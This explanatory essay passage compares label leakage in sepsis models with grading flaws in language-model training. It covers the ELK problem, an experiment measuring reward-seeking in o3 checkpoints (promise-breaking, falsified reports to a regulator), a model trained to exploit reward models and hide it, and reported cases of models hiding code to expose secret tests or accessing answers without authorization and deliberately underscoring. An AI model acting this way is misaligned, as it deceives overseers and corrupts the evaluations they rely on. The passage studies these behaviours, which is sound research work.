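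The vault differs from the sepsis case because the system already contains the information, but the training answers do not reward the reporter for passing it on. A sepsis model that misses a patient without a fever may have received no data that could reveal the illness.

Adding more cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors, but they do not want to rely on them because a sufficiently capable system might find plans that deceive every sensor. Their organization, the Alignment Research Center, later offered prizes for better ideas. Its *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change with the AI's internal calculations. A simulator uses only the video, so its answers should change less than a translator's.

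The proposal has a loophole. A reporter could use the internal calculations as random numbers to pick one of the many situations that would fit the video, then describe that situation. Its answers would depend heavily on the calculations without being any more truthful.

These arguments concern the worst case. They show that good answers to questions people understand do not guarantee honest answers to questions people don't, but they don't estimate how often training produces a simulator. Christiano and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the AI and the person both reason with networks of probabilities. Experiments are needed to find out how real models behave.

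### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Their experiment addressed a related question, whether a model does what its developers intend or what it expects its grader to reward. A grader is whatever scores the model's answers, such as a reward model or a program that tests code. They call the second tendency reward-seeking, and compare it to a pneumonia model that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray.

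As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically. The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

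grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

If the first copy used comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap would be 30 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that followed users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both the grader and users would have a gap of zero.

The method depends on the conflict. When the team first tried documents about only one party, the models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that wrote comprehensions might have been trying to please the user. The team also left out any description of how AI models behave, because a model might simply have imitated it.

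The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, reports that the team trained 36 copies of each version, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of four parties and two directions of preference. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the earliest and latest versions in every pairing that included the grader, while the gaps in the other pairings changed comparatively little. Of the four tests the team examined most closely, two showed clear growth and two showed mixed results.

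A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
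|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Comparing the two conditions shows that the late version's honesty depended on what the model had learned about its grader. In the condition in the third column, the late version broke its promise in 9 percent of runs and the early version in 24 percent, so a tester who had run only that condition would have concluded that the late version was more honest. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

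The levels in the table are less reliable than the gaps. After training on either set of documents, the early version broke its promise less often than before, probably because so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent. With about 300 runs per condition, chance cannot explain the difference between 16 and 78 points. Højmark and colleagues examined other explanations for the trend, including the possibility that later versions remember the documents better, but none adequately accounted for it.

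They also checked the method by training three copies of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to please. On the other three tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. In a model that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on tests, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points. For a second, weaker cheat, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The method seems to detect strong tendencies well but weak ones less reliably.

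The main limitation of the comparison with sepsis is that the grader in the documents was an automatic program. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model's behavior depend on the source of its score, but it does not show that the model copies human mistakes. The versions tested were also unfinished and had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that people used.

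Reward models built to imitate human preferences can also be exploited. Researchers trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and conceal that it did so, and four teams audited it as an exercise. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a copy of that model. Because the researchers taught the original this behavior, it is evidence that a model can have such an aim and hide it, but not that ordinary training produces one.

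### Independent and shared errors

Despite these problems, a model that learns from many raters can be more accurate than any of them. Suppose each rater answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time, and developers take the majority answer. The table's second column assumes that raters make mistakes independently. The third assumes that all raters share a misconception that makes them wrong on one question in ten, and that they make independent mistakes on the rest. Each rater is still right 80 percent of the time overall.

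| Number of raters | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, some shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 90% |

A model trained on one answer each from thousands of people has much the same advantage as a majority vote, because it learns the most common answer to each kind of question. It can be more accurate than a tired or careless rater, just as a sepsis model can be more accurate than a tired doctor. But in the third column, adding raters will not raise accuracy above 90 percent. If developers then test models against the majority answer, a model that copies the shared misconception will score almost 100 percent, and one that is always right will score about 90 percent.

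Agreement between raters can hide the problem. In the second column, any two raters give the same answer to 68 percent of the questions. In the third, they are no more accurate, but they agree on 82 percent because they make the same mistakes more often. A developer who used agreement to measure the quality of the labels would prefer the worse set.

Raters are likely to make the same errors when none of them can check the answer, for example when a program fails only on rare inputs or an argument is too long to follow in the time allowed. It may help to recruit raters with different training, or to give them better tools or more time.

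A model can also surpass its teachers because it has already learned a great deal in its first stage of training, and a flawed label may be enough to show it which task to perform. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. Their best method encouraged GPT-4 to keep its confident answers when the labels disagreed. On a collection of language tasks, GPT-4 trained this way performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5, and better than the model that produced its labels.

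The improvement was much smaller when the model had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues also cautioned that a language model may imitate human errors more easily than a weaker model's errors, because it has learned from so much human writing. The experiment is good evidence that a model trained on imperfect labels can outperform the source of those labels, but weaker evidence that it can do so when the labels contain mistakes people share.

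### Answers that can be checked

Developers do not need human raters when software can check the answer. They can run a program against tests, and proof-checking software accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid. Models have surpassed most human experts on some of these tasks, partly because the grading is not limited by what a rater understands.

Checks can have gaps too. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the independent organization METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose a task's secret tests. They also cite an Anthropic report that Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The second case was literal label leakage, and the score alone would not have revealed it.

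As a label, a medical diagnosis is less objective than the result of a program's tests but more objective than a rater's opinion. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, challenge one another and choose tests. The system and physicians worked through the same simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The results below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

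| Cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

How much these scores mean depends on who decided the right answers. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains that the right answer for each journal case was the diagnosis the journal had published. These reports come from teaching conferences, and a biopsy, a culture or similar evidence usually settles the diagnosis. The published diagnosis is a far better label than a sepsis rule because such evidence can prove the treating doctors' first impressions wrong.

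A language model then judged whether each proposed diagnosis matched the published one, using a five-point scale that physicians had written. The model, o3, also powered the main version of MAI-DxO at the time, so it might have favored answers in its own style. Physicians checked 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 from human doctors. They disagreed with the model's grading in only five cases, and in four of those its grading was too strict, so errors were too rare to produce a lead of 47 percentage points.

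In the simulation, another language model, which had the complete case file including the diagnosis, supplied test results on request. In early trials it replied "Not Available" when asked for a test that the real patient had never had. Nori and colleagues noticed that these replies revealed which lines of inquiry the real doctors had not pursued, much as a missing lactate result can show that nobody suspected sepsis. They changed the model so that it invented a plausible result instead.

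The invented results removed that clue but may have added another. The model that wrote them had the answer, so they may have pointed to the diagnosis more reliably than real tests, which are sometimes misleading. Physicians reviewed 508 replies, flagged eight as possible problems and concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. This is reassuring, but a slight bias toward the correct diagnosis would be hard to spot in single replies.

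Journal editors also choose cases in which doctors eventually identified the illness, which excludes any illness that every doctor missed. The cases include no healthy people, so a system could do well on them even if it would diagnose a healthy person with a rare disease.

*MAI-DxO de Microsoft* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the emergency cases came from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database of visits to a Boston hospital. Its diagnoses are billing codes. If the researchers took the correct answers from these codes, the 80 percent partly measures agreement with the doctors who treated the patients. An independent review of each case would provide a stronger label. The physicians in the study were scored against the same answers, so a poor label alone would not explain why the system did better.

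Blanco also reports that the language model GPT-5 alone solved 78.9 percent of the journal cases, so most of the ability came from the underlying model. GPT-5 learned largely from human writing yet outperformed the physicians, which is evidence that a model trained on human data can exceed human judgment. But the comparison was with individual generalists, and no patient's care depended on the results. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which researchers will compare the system's assessments with those of physicians. They will also need to follow the patients to learn who was right when the assessments differ.

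### Where the comparison breaks down

A rater reads the model's answer before judging it, so the answer can influence the label. Researchers usually produce a sepsis label by applying a rule to the patient's record afterwards, so a model can affect the label only if clinicians see its alerts. Even then, developers do not normally train a sepsis model to produce the alerts that doctors find most convincing, whereas preference training rewards a language model for whatever raters like.

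Optimizing a language model's answers for high reward makes rare errors in the reward model far more serious. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong but so persuasive that both raters and the reward model score it above any correct answer. An answer picked at random would be one of these 1 percent of the time. If developers instead generate 100 answers to each question and keep the one with the highest reward, they will keep a persuasive wrong answer about 63 percent of the time, because that is how often the 100 answers include at least one. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect because it makes such answers more common.

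In other ways, labeling is easier for language models. Developers can ask a rater to judge both good and bad answers, whereas a hospital's records may contain no test for patients nobody suspected of having sepsis. Developers can also show the same answer to a second rater, or to the first one again with more time, but nobody can repeat a doctor's decision from 2017 with the patient in the same condition.

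For some requests, the rater's preference is itself what the developer wants to know. If somebody asks for a funnier wedding speech, there is no hidden fact for the rater to miss, as a clinician might miss sepsis. Relying on raters' preferences is most risky when people want the truth but approve of whatever seems true to them.

### Tests that carry over

Several tests of sepsis models have close counterparts for language models.

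| Test of a sepsis model | Counterpart for a language model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discard scores after a clinician's first order | Score only questions for which the model's input contains nobody's verdict | Leaves fewer cases, and often harder ones |
| Predict the label from orders alone, without results | Predict raters' choices from the length, layout and tone of the answers | Better answers may also be longer |
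| Change the label but keep the same patients | Train one model on ratings and another on checked answers to the same questions | Works only where answers can be checked |
| Compare the label with a later outcome | Have experts or automatic tests check a random sample of both approved and rejected answers | Experts may share the raters' errors |
| Hide alerts from clinicians for some patients | Have some raters answer the question before they see the model's answer | Takes more of the raters' time |

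The first test lowered the AUROC of Epic's original model to 0.47, and it could change a coding assistant's results just as much. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, human reviewers have already commented on 60 of them, and the assistant receives those comments along with the code. It reports 66 bugs, all real, including 58 that were in the comments and eight new ones. It has found 66 percent of all the bugs but only 20 percent of the 40 that the reviewers missed. The second figure better measures what the assistant adds. To calculate it, evaluators need a way to find the bugs that reviewers missed, such as running the program on many unusual inputs.

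Timing also matters for diagnosis. The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors* describes a study in which researchers tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients at Beth Israel. They graded the model at three points between triage and admission to the hospital, and overall it did better than two experienced physicians. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that 67 percent of the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct, compared with 55 percent of the physicians'. The triage results are the most informative because the record then contains fewer of the treating doctors' tests and conclusions, though it may still contain a nurse's suspicion.

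Evaluators of sepsis models could also borrow from Højmark's experiment. They could make two copies of a patient's record, adding only an antibiotic order to one and only a fall in blood pressure to the other. If the order raised the model's score much more than the fall in blood pressure did, the model would be relying more on the doctor's decision than on the patient's condition. A hospital that can run the model on edited records could do this without knowing the model's formula. The test would directly measure how far a prescription alone can move the score, though it would not reveal sepsis that everyone had missed.
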